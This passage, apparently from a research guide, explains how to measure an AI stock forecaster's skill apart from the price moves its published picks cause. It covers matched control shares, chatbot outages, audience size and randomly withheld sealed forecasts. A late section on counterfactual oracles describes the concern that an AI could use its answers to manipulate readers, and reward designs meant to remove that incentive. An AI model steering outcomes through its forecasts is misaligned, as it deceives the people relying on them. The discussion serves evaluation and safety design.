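In the newspaper's own results, however, the professionals beat the darts. Over 142 six-month contests, they gained an average of 10.2%, compared with 3.5% for the darts and 5.6% for the Dow Jones index, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Journal's Dartboard Retires After 14 Years of Stock Picks* (2002). The contest measured gains from the closing price on the day before publication, so no reader of the column could have bought at that price. In the sample that Liang and colleagues studied, the professionals led the darts by 3.92 percentage points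 over the first two days. A jump of that size, if it lasted, would account for more than half of the 6.7-point lead in the newspaper's results. Burton Malkiel, the economist whose book inspired the contest, also said that the professionals tended to choose riskier shares, which rise faster in a rising market, and the market was rising for most of those years.

The choice of control also changes how skilled the experts appear. Atkins and Sundali, in *Portfolio managers versus the darts*, found that the experts beat the darts by a wide margin but beat five market indices by a statistically insignificant amount. A dart is as likely to hit a small company as a large one, whereas the Dow contains only very large companies. Dart picks control well for the effect of appearing in the newspaper but poorly for the kind of share that professionals like.

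### Random picks as a test for luck

An evaluator can improve on choosing shares entirely at random by matching each placebo to a real pick. A computer draws the placebo at random from shares with similar traits and gives it the real pick's publication date. It then calculates both returns in the same way.

Repeating this 1,000 times produces 1,000 placebo track records. Suppose 100 real picks gained an average of 1.1% over five days, and only 12 of the placebo records did at least as well. The p-value is then (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.013. Returns don't follow a bell curve, because a few shares double or triple while none can lose more than 100%, and this test doesn't assume that they do. *Improved Methods for Tests of Long‐Run Abnormal Stock Returns* (Lyon, Barber and Tsai, 1999) found that tests are reliable in random samples when they use carefully built reference portfolios and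 compare results with a distribution generated from actual returns.

The placebos also test the evaluator's own method. If random shares appear to jump on day 0, something is wrong with the benchmark or the dates.

The placebo picks should cluster the way the real picks do. If a system recommends ten chipmakers on one morning and the placebos come from ten different industries, the average of the placebos will vary much less than the average of the real picks. Ordinary luck in one industry would then look like an exceptional result. Since chipmakers make up so much of AI portfolios, the evaluator should match on industry as well, at least when testing for luck. For systems that favour famous companies, matching on the number of recent news articles also makes sense.

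A placebo can help test one part of a strategy. *Unanimously Bullish* compared the policy's sales with random sales on the same dates and found no significant difference (p = 0.16). The policy's apparent skill therefore came from what it bought.

### Four controls for an AI forecaster

Beating random picks shows that a record is unlikely to be luck, but not whether the gains came from skill or from followers' buying. In a hypothetical case, a system's published picks gain 4% in five days. Of that, 1 point matches the gain in similar shares, 0.8 points come from good news the system foresaw, and 2.2 points come from followers' buying. The evaluator doesn't know this breakdown, but can learn about it by comparing the picks with different controls.

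| Control | Its five-day gain | Lead of the published picks | What the lead measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares with matched traits | 1.0% | 3.0 points | Skill and influence together |
| The system's runner-up choices | 1.5% | 2.5 points | Influence, plus any difference in quality |
| The system's unpublished picks | 1.8% | 2.2 points | Influence |
| Picks from an equally able model with few followers | 1.8% | 2.2 points | Influence, if the models really are equally able |

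In a second comparison, the unpublished picks beat the random shares by 0.8 points. Nobody could act on these picks, so this lead measures forecasting skill directly.

Runner-up choices are the easiest to set up of the controls that use the system's own judgement. The operator asks for a ranked list of 20 shares, publishes the top ten and keeps a dated record of the rest. All 20 come from the same model and reflect the same day's news. The top ten should be somewhat better if the ranking has any predictive value, and in the table this difference adds 0.3 points to the apparent influence. To judge how much the ranking matters, the evaluator can check whether shares ranked 11 to 15 do better than those ranked 16 to 20. Comparing only the tenth and eleventh choices reduces the difference in quality, but it needs many more lists.

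Unpublished picks avoid the problem only if they are withheld at random. If an editor removes the recommendations that look doubtful, the unpublished picks will tend to do worse than the published ones, and the evaluator will mistake the editor's good judgement for the system's influence.

An outside evaluator with no access to the operator's records can still use another model's picks as a control. The evaluator has to establish that model's ability on questions that neither system can influence, and similar scores in a forecasting tournament would not prove that the two models are equally good at choosing small companies. The models may also tend to pick different kinds of shares, so the evaluator should subtract the return on matched random shares from the return on each model's picks before comparing them.

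Good controls can reveal information that a reversal test would miss. The earlier pick, for example, stayed up 3.3% for 50 days because slowly absorbed good news offset the fading price pressure. Unpublished picks with the same prospects would start with no gain and rise by 3.3% over the 50 days. The published picks' lead would shrink from 3.3 points to zero, showing that the announcement effect was temporary, and the rise in the unpublished picks would show that the system had real foresight. If the picks had contained no information, the lead would also have shrunk to zero, but because the published picks fell.

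### When the control shares move too

All of these comparisons assume that publication and other AI advice don't affect the prices of the control shares. If publication raises the price of the picks by A, and the same followers or other advisers raise the price of the controls by C, the comparison measures A − C. For example, if A is 3% and other AI systems' recommendations have raised the price of the control shares by 1%, the evaluator will find an effect of only 2%.

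Selling causes the opposite error. Followers may sell other shares to pay for the picks, particularly in copy trading, where a portfolio often drops one company to add another. The dropped share is a poor control, even though the system chose it recently, because followers' selling can lower its price. If that selling lowers its price by 3% while followers' buying raises the pick's price by 3%, the measured effect is 6%, twice the true figure. The evaluator should exclude recent holdings from the controls and, where possible, check the operator's order records to see what else followers sold.

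Using another model's picks as the control is especially risky because the two models may recommend the same shares. If the popular model also recommends 60% of the less popular model's picks, its followers will raise those prices too. A true jump of 3% would then appear as 1.2%, because the control would rise by 1.8%.

Recent studies differ on how much overlap to expect. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six models to rate 133,867 headlines about 3,895 American shares as good, unknown or bad. For the next day's return, the average spread in ratings was smaller than if five models had agreed and the sixth had differed by one step. For the next week's return, it was larger than if three had said "good" and three "unknown". Models that gave different ratings also tended to give different reasons, so the disagreement was not just random noise.

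*Unanimously Bullish* found much less disagreement. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all made a call on the same share in a calm market, all three returned Buy 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models provided about as much independent evidence as 1.03 models (3/(1 + 2 × 0.96)). These figures exaggerate the agreement somewhat, because they leave out every occasion when one of the models returned Hold. They also cover only 24 large companies, mostly in technology, while Cheng and colleagues studied thousands of companies, using headlines from 2023 and 2024.

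Newer models may well agree with each other more than the older ones did. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining trading was more similar between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Choosing a control model from a different company therefore offers little protection against overlap. A weaker control model might overlap less, but it would no longer match the ability of the model being scored.

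A model with few direct users may be influential through other products that run on it. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers a market in which millions of AI advisers run on the same few models. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that funds using different kinds of model may still buy and sell the same shares. The evaluator should therefore compare the actual recommendations and trades.

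The overlap can change with the news, so one comparison at the start of the study isn't enough. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five trading agents from each of three small models. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and all the agents' combined orders switched from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases. Real investors use larger models and don't follow them automatically, so real shifts could be much smaller.

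There is less evidence about what happens when many investors use the same model. Alsahli (2026) argues in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* that they will crowd into the same trades and make the same mistakes together. *Unanimously Bullish* cites research in which orders for shares of hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with crowding but doesn't show which shares the chatbot recommended.

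For large, famous companies, an evaluator should assume that most capable models recommend the same shares, so another model's picks are a poor control. This matters less because followers can barely move those prices, but they would have the most influence on the share prices of small companies. Two models may rarely recommend the same small company because there are thousands to choose from, but nobody seems to have measured this.

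The evaluator can measure it by asking the other popular chatbots for recommendations every day and recording their answers before publication. An evaluator who drops every control share that another chatbot recommends must also drop every published pick that another chatbot recommends. Otherwise, picks that several other chatbots may recommend would be compared with controls that none of them recommend. Applying the rule to both groups limits the result to shares that this system alone recommended.

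Using controls at several degrees of similarity can help show whether an announcement also moved the controls' prices. After the article about EntreMed, other biotechnology shares rose too, so the closest matches were the worst controls. An evaluator could compare a biotechnology pick first with similar biotechnology companies, then with other healthcare companies, and then with companies of the same size in unrelated industries. If the estimated jump grows as the controls become less similar, followers probably bought the close matches as well. If the jump shrinks, followers may have sold the close matches to pay for the pick. Differences between the industries could produce either pattern, so the evaluator should run the same comparison on days when the system published nothing.

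## Using outages and audience size to measure influence

Control shares are unreliable when the AI's followers trade them too. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing how the same share behaves when the audience can reach the AI and when it can't. If a recommendation moves the price because people read it, the effect should disappear during outages and grow with the audience. Outages and audience size should make no difference if the AI only predicted good news about the company.

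### Outages as natural experiments

An outage stops all of a chatbot's answers at once, usually because of a technical fault unrelated to the stock market. This makes it a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one thing and, ideally, little else.

Suppose a chatbot fails from 11:00 to 13:00 on a Wednesday. The evaluator compares each share's trading in those two hours with its trading in the same two hours on the previous five trading days. The hours have to match because people trade much more near the open and the close than at midday. Wednesday may also have been unusual for other reasons, so the evaluator adds a second comparison, with similar shares that the chatbot doesn't recommend:

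effect of access = (recommended − similar shares, service working) − (recommended − similar shares, outage)

If the recommended share usually gains 0.30% more than similar shares in those two hours, but only 0.05% more during outages, then access to the chatbot adds about 0.25 percentage points, and the other 0.05 points would have occurred without it.

An effect of that size is practically impossible to detect in one share, and even a large sample may not be enough. In the earlier example of a pick that adds 3% to a price over 20 trading days, two hours of followers' buying adds less than 0.05%. Under the same assumption about noise as before, an evaluator would need about 5,400 independent cases of a two-hour outage affecting a recommended share. The published studies instead measure how trading in general changes when investors lose access to an AI, which is easier to detect.

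### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages that occurred during American trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to about four hours. Two articles from the researchers' own university give different estimates of the fall in trading volume. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reported a fall of roughly 10%. Lee, in the later *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reported a fall of roughly 6% of the average level. Both declines are surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old.

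Trading volume began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage. The delay fits investors who use ChatGPT to work through documents before they decide. Volume would have dropped at once if they had been buying shares the moment ChatGPT named them. The fall was also larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently. Chong adds that professional investors cut their trading more than small investors did.

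Xiaoxue He used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study trading by small investors, identifying their trades by the tiny price discounts that brokers typically give them. Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages than in the same five-minute intervals on the five previous trading days, and their number of trades was 6.3% lower.

The data set has 1.56 million observations, but they come from just 21 outages, so a few unusual days could strongly affect the results. A placebo test moved the date of each outage one day earlier. These false outages should have had no effect, and the estimates were not statistically significant, but they were not comfortably close to zero either. The t-statistic for the number of trades was −1.64, against −2.40 for the real outages.

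OpenAI's incident reports give causes for 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs, database trouble and power failures at data centres. None of these has an obvious connection to share prices. A rush of worried investors overloading ChatGPT could not easily explain a fall in trading, because trading would then have been heavier than usual. A power failure that also took down investors' other tools could explain a fall, so Cheng, Lin and Zhao searched the news for other services that failed at the same time.

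A small experiment supports the idea that access itself changes what people do. *The Double-Edged Mind* describes an online investment task in which 374 participants had a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Those with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it.

### Better information or shared mistakes

Both outage studies found that *price impact*, the amount by which a trade of a given size moves the price, fell while ChatGPT was down. He estimated a fall of 15%. If a purchase normally pushes a price up by 2 cents, the same purchase would push it up by about 1.7 cents during an outage. The gap between the best buying and selling quotes, called the *bid-ask spread*, also narrowed in He's data, as it did in an earlier version of the other study, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*

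The researchers disagree about what this means. Cheng, Lin and Zhao think that ChatGPT helps some investors trade on better information. Dealers lose money to better-informed traders, so they protect themselves by moving their prices further after each trade. When ChatGPT is down, fewer traders are well informed, so dealers move their prices less.

He thinks that ChatGPT leads small investors to make the same mistakes together. Small investors tend to buy after a price falls and sell after it rises, which makes it easier for others to trade. This tendency was nearly six times as strong during ChatGPT outages. When more people are willing to take the other side of a trade, each trade moves the price less.

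Lower price impact and narrower spreads fit both accounts, so they cannot decide between them. Whether prices later reverse is more useful evidence.

The table combines coefficients from He's slides for a June 2026 conference. A positive coefficient means the price later moved in the same direction as small investors' orders, and a negative one means it moved in the opposite direction.

| Small investors' orders | ChatGPT working, 15 minutes later | ChatGPT working, 3 days later | Outage, 15 minutes later | Outage, 3 days later |
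|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net selling | +0.010 | −0.196 | −0.020 | +0.288 |
| Net buying | +0.019 | +0.160 | +0.017 | −0.385 |

The selling row is the main evidence for overreaction. Prices fell after small investors sold and had recovered three days later when ChatGPT was working, but not during outages. However, this difference is significant only at the 10% level, at six of the seven horizons tested, and never at the 5% level.

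The buying row shows the opposite pattern. Prices rose after small investors bought with ChatGPT available and fell after they bought without it. The difference is significant at the 1% level after three days, although the paper's text reports no significant difference for buying. This is one of 14 results, so it may be due to chance. But AI stock picks are mostly recommendations to buy, and these results don't suggest that ChatGPT made prices more likely to reverse after small investors bought.

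The evidence in He's study that ChatGPT makes investors think alike is also mixed. Share prices moved together less during outages, when the strongest common pattern within industries explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% at other times. But if ChatGPT were making small investors trade alike, their orders should be more one-sided when it is working, and the study found no significant difference. It also found that disagreement about individual shares rose during outages, using measures based on unusually high trading volume. This is odd because small investors were trading less, and Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that total volume fell as well.

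Several other findings favour the information account. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* measured the *variance ratio* during ChatGPT outages. The ratio might be, for example, the variance of ten-minute returns divided by twice the variance of five-minute returns. It is about 1 if prices absorb news at once, and higher if they absorb it in stages, because one move then tends to follow another in the same direction. The ratio rose during outages, so prices seem to have taken longer to absorb news without ChatGPT.

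Hedge funds also appear to have profited from AI. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that funds that adopted AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that did not, and used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. Another version of the paper puts the difference at 2 to 4 points and reports that the funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the gap between informed and uninformed investors. This wider gap would explain why spreads narrow during ChatGPT outages.

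The Italian ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in spring 2023, had the opposite effect on spreads. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign ones who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, forecasts became less accurate, and spreads widened. The length of the interruption may explain the difference. A two-hour outage could remove the advantage of a few well-informed traders, while a four-week ban could also reduce what analysts publish, leaving everyone else less informed and dealers more exposed to the traders who are still well informed.

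A second study of the ban complicates the claim that ChatGPT makes investors trade alike. According to He's summary, Even-Tov and colleagues found that during the ban, the shares within investors' portfolios became more correlated with each other and the portfolios became more volatile, but abnormal performance didn't change. So ChatGPT may have helped these investors diversify, even if it didn't help them pick better shares.

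On balance, the information account explains more of the evidence, at least for professional investors. Both accounts could be right, since they mostly concern different investors. A hedge fund might use ChatGPT to read a company's financial statements faster, while thousands of small investors sell too much on the same vague warning.

A better test would look at days when important news and an outage coincide. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic designed one in a March 2026 paper that LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* They used outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025 that coincided with news and lasted past the close of trading. They measured each share's daily return against a control portfolio. If AI speeds up the absorption of news, a share's price should react less on the day of an outage and make up the difference later. If AI causes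 overreaction, the price should still react less that day, but no later move should make up the difference.

### When an outage doesn't cut off the advice

During an outage of one chatbot, investors can ask another. If half of the investors who used ChatGPT switched to a rival and traded as before, the 5.6% fall in small investors' volume would have been 11.2% without the switching. Switching matters more now than it did in 2023. The big institutions already use several AI tools, as the researcher Cheng Qiang points out in Lee's article. If the rival recommends the same shares, investors who switch will make much the same trades, and the outage will show almost no effect.

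Comparing outages at one provider with simultaneous outages at several would show how much switching between providers matters. If trading volume falls much further when ChatGPT and Claude fail together than expected from their separate outages, many investors must have been switching to the other when only one failed.

Researchers now have far more outages to work with. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu counted 709 disruptions lasting between an hour and a day among 17 developers of the underlying models, an average of more than one a day. Many were presumably too minor or local to affect investors.

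Wu also shows that AI's influence can outlast access to it. The study followed automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at AI coding services, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual.

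Similarly, in copy trading, followers' accounts would still copy a trade if Claude went down after the managers of the Claude portfolio had posted it. An evaluator who used Claude's outages to measure the followers' effect on prices would find that prices hardly changed and might wrongly conclude that the portfolio had no influence. The evaluator would need outages of the copying platform instead.

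The rebound in Wu's data suggests that a short outage may delay the announcement effect instead of removing it. Someone who cannot reach a chatbot at noon may ask the same question at two o'clock and buy the same share. Evaluators should therefore follow prices and volume for at least the rest of the day. If volume rises above normal once the service returns, investors had only postponed some of their trades.

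### Using the size of the audience

Audience size offers a comparison that does not depend on the service failing. The *Mad Money* study found that Cramer's picks jumped more on evenings when more wealthy households were watching. An evaluator can look for the same pattern among an AI system's picks by fitting

jump = c + g × audience

Here g is the extra jump per follower and c is the jump the pick would have had with no followers. Suppose a copy-trading service's picks jumped by 1.2% on average when it had 20,000 followers and by 2.0% when it had 40,000. Then g is 0.04 percentage points per thousand followers and c is 0.4%, so followers caused an estimated 1.6 points of the 2.0% jump.

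That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the effect grows linearly with audience size. If it grows with the square root of the audience instead, the same two averages give a c of about −0.7%, which would mean that the picks were bad. More data at 20,000 and 40,000 followers could not show which curve is right. Picks from when the service had only 5,000 followers would help, because the straight line predicts a jump of 0.6% for them and the square root predicts about 0.2%.

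Audiences also grow for reasons connected with performance. In one month, investors nearly doubled the money copying the Claude portfolio, which had already made large gains. If a system does well and then attracts followers, or improves while attracting them, its later picks will look better even if the followers have no effect on prices. Audience changes unrelated to the picks give a fairer comparison, such as a drop during a public holiday in a country where many followers live, provided the shares trade in another country.

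Even a perfect estimate of g would not separate price pressure from information, because a larger audience also spreads accurate news further. The evaluator would still need a reversal test.

Some researchers use outages to work out which companies' shares AI users trade most. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao scored each company by how much its trading volume changed while ChatGPT was down. They found that the share prices of companies with more AI-assisted trading reflected information better in the long run. This result is less secure than the finding that volume fell during outages, because companies whose shares are popular with AI users may differ from others in many ways.

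The scores for single companies are also likely to be mostly noise. If a share's volume over two hours typically varies by 40% of its average, the standard error of its average change across eight outages would be about 14%, more than twice the 6% effect. An evaluator could still compare large groups of high-scoring and low-scoring companies to see whether an AI system's picks jump more in the first group.

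*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* used scores of this kind to study what happens as the AI audience grows. In its theoretical model, each new user brings some information into prices but also makes many of the same mistakes as other users, so prices should become more efficient at first and less efficient later. In the data, price efficiency did rise more for companies with more exposure to ChatGPT after its launch, and the gains peaked after about 10.5 months, around October 2023.

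The timing could reflect many things besides the number of users, since OpenAI released a much better model during those months and competitors launched their own. It therefore doesn't establish that the audience had become too large by then. Still, Cheng Qiang raises a similar worry in Lee's article, saying that the gain in efficiency came while relatively few people were trading with ChatGPT and may not last once everyone does. An announcement effect measured when an AI system has 10,000 followers may thus be a poor guide to its effect when it has a million.

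### Linking answers to trades

Outages and audience size measure the effect of access to an AI, not the accuracy of any particular forecast. The 5.6% fall in small investors' trading volume covers everyone who was using ChatGPT, whether it told them to buy or sell or only explained a balance sheet. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 small investors in which nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. An outage would have the same effect on volume whether or not ChatGPT's forecasts that week were accurate.

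An evaluator also needs to know what the AI told people. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this than the outage studies by examining 1.7 million questions about shares that users asked one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Two of the researchers describe the results in HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*. When the platform's answers about a company were more positive, its shares tended to have higher abnormal returns that day, especially if users reacted well to the answers. Days with more questions about a company also had heavier trading and wider spreads.

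The researchers say this does not show that AI moves share prices. A company that announces good results in the morning will get favourable answers from AI and a higher share price, even if no one who reads the answers buys its shares. Daily data cannot show whether the favourable answers or the price rise came first.

Hourly data combined with outages could. The evaluator would need these records:

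| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Buy, hold and sell answers for each share in each hour | The direction and amount of the advice |
| Number of different users who received them | The size of the audience |
| Model version | Whether the advice changed because the model did |
| Start, end and region of each outage | Who could not get advice, and when |
| Orders from the same users' brokerage accounts | Whether they acted on the answers |
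| Users' holdings and unfilled orders before they asked | Whether they had already decided |

A chatbot gives no answers during an outage, so the evaluator has to estimate how many it would have given, using the same hours on earlier days. The evaluator can then fit

R = share effect + time effect + γN + β(N × W) + e

R is a share's return over the period, and N is the expected number of buy answers minus sell answers, in thousands. W is 1 when the service is working and 0 during an outage. The share and time effects remove each share's usual return and market-wide movements. The γ term accounts for chatbots tending to recommend shares that are rising anyway, and β is the extra return for every thousand buy answers that users can read.

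In the first example, the recommended share beat similar shares by 0.30% over two hours when the service was working and by 0.05% during an outage. If the chatbot would normally have given 2,000 more buy answers than sell answers in that time, β is 0.125 percentage points per thousand and γ is 0.025.

An estimate of β would let the evaluator correct a forecast's score. Suppose the same share gains 1.5% one day after the chatbot has given a net 4,000 buy answers. Those answers account for about 0.5 points of the gain, so the evaluator should score the forecast against the roughly 1.0% the share would have gained without them. The correction is an average, so the evaluator needs separate estimates for companies of different sizes, each based on many outages.

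The last two records in the table are the hardest to get because they usually belong to a different company from the one that runs the chatbot. That is beginning to change as new services let people place orders through an AI assistant. PYMNTS's *Investors Can Now Trade Directly Inside AI Chatbots* describes several, including one from Robinhood. A company that runs such a service could match each answer to the trade that followed it, and could publish hourly totals for each share without revealing anyone's conversations.

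Matching answers to trades would still not prove that the answers caused the trades, because someone who asks whether to buy a share is often already about to buy it. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem in their pension experiment by randomly assigning people different advice. Outside an experiment, an evaluator has to wait for an outage to interrupt the advice, unless the operator is willing to withhold some of it.

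## Sealed forecasts and randomly withheld publication

An operator willing to withhold some of its forecasts can choose at random which ones to publish, rather than wait for an outage. The published and withheld groups then differ only in publication and chance. Researchers who studied newspaper columns and *Mad Money* could not do this because they could not stop a tip from going out.

### Sealing the forecasts and drawing lots

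The evaluator starts by fixing the questions, the dates and the rules for judging the answers. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which tests ways of spotting promising research fields early, freezes all the candidates on one day, requires exactly twenty topics per list, and sets out beforehand how to judge each outcome. The fixed length stops a forecaster from adding names until one succeeds. For share picks, the list might be ten small companies every Monday, judged on their returns over the next five trading days minus the returns on matched shares.

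The system then makes its forecasts, and the operator commits to them with a *cryptographic hash*. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one digit gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code. The operator publishes the code on Monday and the full set of forecasts once the outcomes are known. Anyone can then recompute the code and check that it matches.

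*Foresight Arena* (2026), a contest for AI forecasters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, uses hashes in this way. Each forecast is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, in hundredths of a percent, so a rival could hash all 10,001 possible forecasts and see which one matched. To prevent this, entrants add a long random secret, called a *salt*, before hashing. They reveal their forecasts after the entry deadline but before the outcomes are known, which is too early if an evaluator wants to prevent anyone from acting on them.

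The operator must also prove when it made the code. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) submitted its codes to three independent OpenTimestamps servers to anchor them in Bitcoin's public ledger, which nobody involved in the study controls.

A hash proves that a forecast wasn't changed, but not that it was the only one the operator submitted. With ten yes-or-no questions, an operator could submit hashes of all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later reveal only the correct set. The evaluator should therefore accept one hash per round, in a place agreed beforehand, and mark as wrong any forecast that the operator fails to reveal.

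The random draw that decides which forecasts are published comes after the operator has committed to them, because an operator that knew the result earlier could save its best forecasts for either the published or the withheld group. The operator could announce in advance how it will use a random number that someone else draws after the commitment deadline, such as a state lottery result.

Finally, the evaluator scores every forecast. The withheld group's scores measure forecasting skill, because nobody could act on those forecasts. For the announcement effect, the estimate is

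average outcome of published forecasts − average outcome of withheld forecasts

Suppose 300 published picks beat matched shares by an average of 2.4% over five days, and 100 withheld picks beat them by 0.5%. Publication added about 1.9 percentage points. If the picks are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(s²/300 + s²/100), where s is the standard deviation of a single pick's five-day return. With s at 4.5%, the 95% confidence interval is 0.9 to 2.9 points for the announcement effect and −0.4% to 1.4% for the withheld picks' lead over matched shares. The evaluator could conclude that publication moves prices, but could not yet tell whether the system can pick shares.

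*Actions Have Consequences* explains why the lottery is necessary. Outcomes usually differ between the cases where a forecaster says "yes" and those where it says "no", because the forecaster sorted the cases by how they differ. The paper's test instead assigns predictions by coin toss and checks whether the outcomes still differ. An operator could hardly do that to real investors, since many of the published forecasts would be made up, whereas random withholding requires no false forecasts.

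### Two forecasts for every question

If publication changes the outcome, no single probability can be right for both published and withheld forecasts. Suppose a share has a 55% chance of beating similar shares if the operator withholds the forecast and a 70% chance if the operator publishes it. The table shows the expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Withheld (true chance 55%) | Published (true chance 70%) |
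|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.248 | 0.233 |
| 70% | 0.270 | 0.210 |

A system that predicts its followers' buying and answers 70% does worse in the withheld group than one that always answers 50%, which would score 0.25. The first system may also have an accurate estimate of the chance without publication, 55%, but the scorers didn't ask for it.

Before the lottery, the evaluator should ask for one forecast of the outcome if publication is withheld and another if it goes ahead, and score each only on the cases where its condition occurred. The operator has to decide beforehand exactly what readers will see, because the second forecast must account for the effect of showing it to them.

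The forecast for the withheld case is more trustworthy than the one for the published case. It has one correct answer, since nobody sees it and it cannot affect the outcome. The forecast for the published case still has all the scoring problems described earlier. An evaluator can report both scores, but a developer who uses them for training should reward only the forecast for the withheld case.

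### Rewarding only hidden answers

That rule comes from a proposal for controlling very powerful AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions, and worried that it would use its answers to manipulate its readers. Their *counterfactual oracle* occasionally has its answer hidden in what they call an erasure event. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

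reward = I × S(f, Y)

where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people saw it, and S is a proper score. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it has no reason to influence them and always forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the causes and effects. No path leads from the answer, through the real world, to the reward.

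The earlier example of the company whose profit partly follows the forecast comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were kept hidden, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because publishing a forecast that would otherwise have been correct raised the profit by 30%. If all the companies came up equally often, the typical error on published forecasts would settle at about 4.4.

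*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. This would remove the incentive to manipulate without hiding any real answers, but it would not help an evaluator, who needs real outcomes to compare.

### Unequal chances of publication

A forecaster may also influence which of its forecasts get tested, as in the earlier example of the manager who picks one of two projects. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), solve this by having the manager choose partly at random and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the manager's choice.

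If a project had a 10% chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by ten. Since the project is chosen only a tenth of the time, the forecaster expects to gain the same amount from an honest forecast whatever the probabilities are. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Chen and colleagues also proved that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of being chosen, and that the manager's largest possible loss grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero.

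An operator can use the same weights if it wants to publish its strongest picks more often. Suppose it has 100 strong picks, which would each gain 2% if unpublished, and 100 weak ones, which would gain nothing. It publishes 90% of the strong picks and 50% of the weak ones, and publication adds 1 percentage point to the gain of each published pick. The 140 published picks gain 2.29% on average and the 60 withheld picks 0.33%, so a simple comparison gives an announcement effect of 1.95 points, almost twice the true effect.

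With the weights, each withheld strong pick counts 10 times (1/0.1) and each withheld weak pick counts twice (1/0.5), so the withheld average becomes 1%. Weighting the published picks the same way gives 2%, and the difference is the correct 1 point. The correction adds noise, because just 10 strong picks now have half the weight in the withheld average.

Boeken and colleagues note that the scorer must know these probabilities or have an unbiased way to estimate the weights, and that it is unclear whether such a method exists. An operator that runs its own lottery knows the probabilities exactly. Even then, the weights only remove the reward for influencing whether a forecast is published, so a system can still gain by changing the outcome once people have seen its forecast.

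### What unseen forecasts by GPT-4 showed

Nobody seems to have run the full design on an AI stock picker with a large following, but researchers have tested forecasts that no investor saw. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each news headline about an American company was good or bad for its share price in the short term. The paper's latest version, from October 2025, covers 4,123 companies between October 2021 and May 2024, after the model's training data ended in September 2021. The researchers collected the answers after the prices had moved, so the answers could not have affected those prices.

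For overnight news, shares with headlines GPT-4 rated as good had risen 1.27% by the time the market opened, and those with headlines it rated as bad had fallen 1.79%. A portfolio that bought the first group and sold the second short would have gained on 93.3% of days, but nobody could have earned this by reading the headlines, because prices had moved before trading opened. The result shows that GPT-4 interprets news much as investors do, but not that it knows something they don't.

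The later drift is a better test of foresight. Buying and short selling at the open earned an average of 34 basis points (0.34%) by the close, before trading costs, of which 26 came from the shares with bad news. The portfolio earned another 19 basis points the next day and nothing detectable after that. GPT-4's forecasts did not significantly predict drift after earnings reports, which investors understand quickly, but they predicted about 26 basis points of drift after news of insiders trading their own company's shares.

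Real forecasting skill can be worth very little to a system's followers, and few investors could have kept these gains after trading costs. The strategy traded about 190% of the portfolio's value each day, so a cost of 20 basis points per trade would take about 38 basis points a day and turn the profit into a loss.

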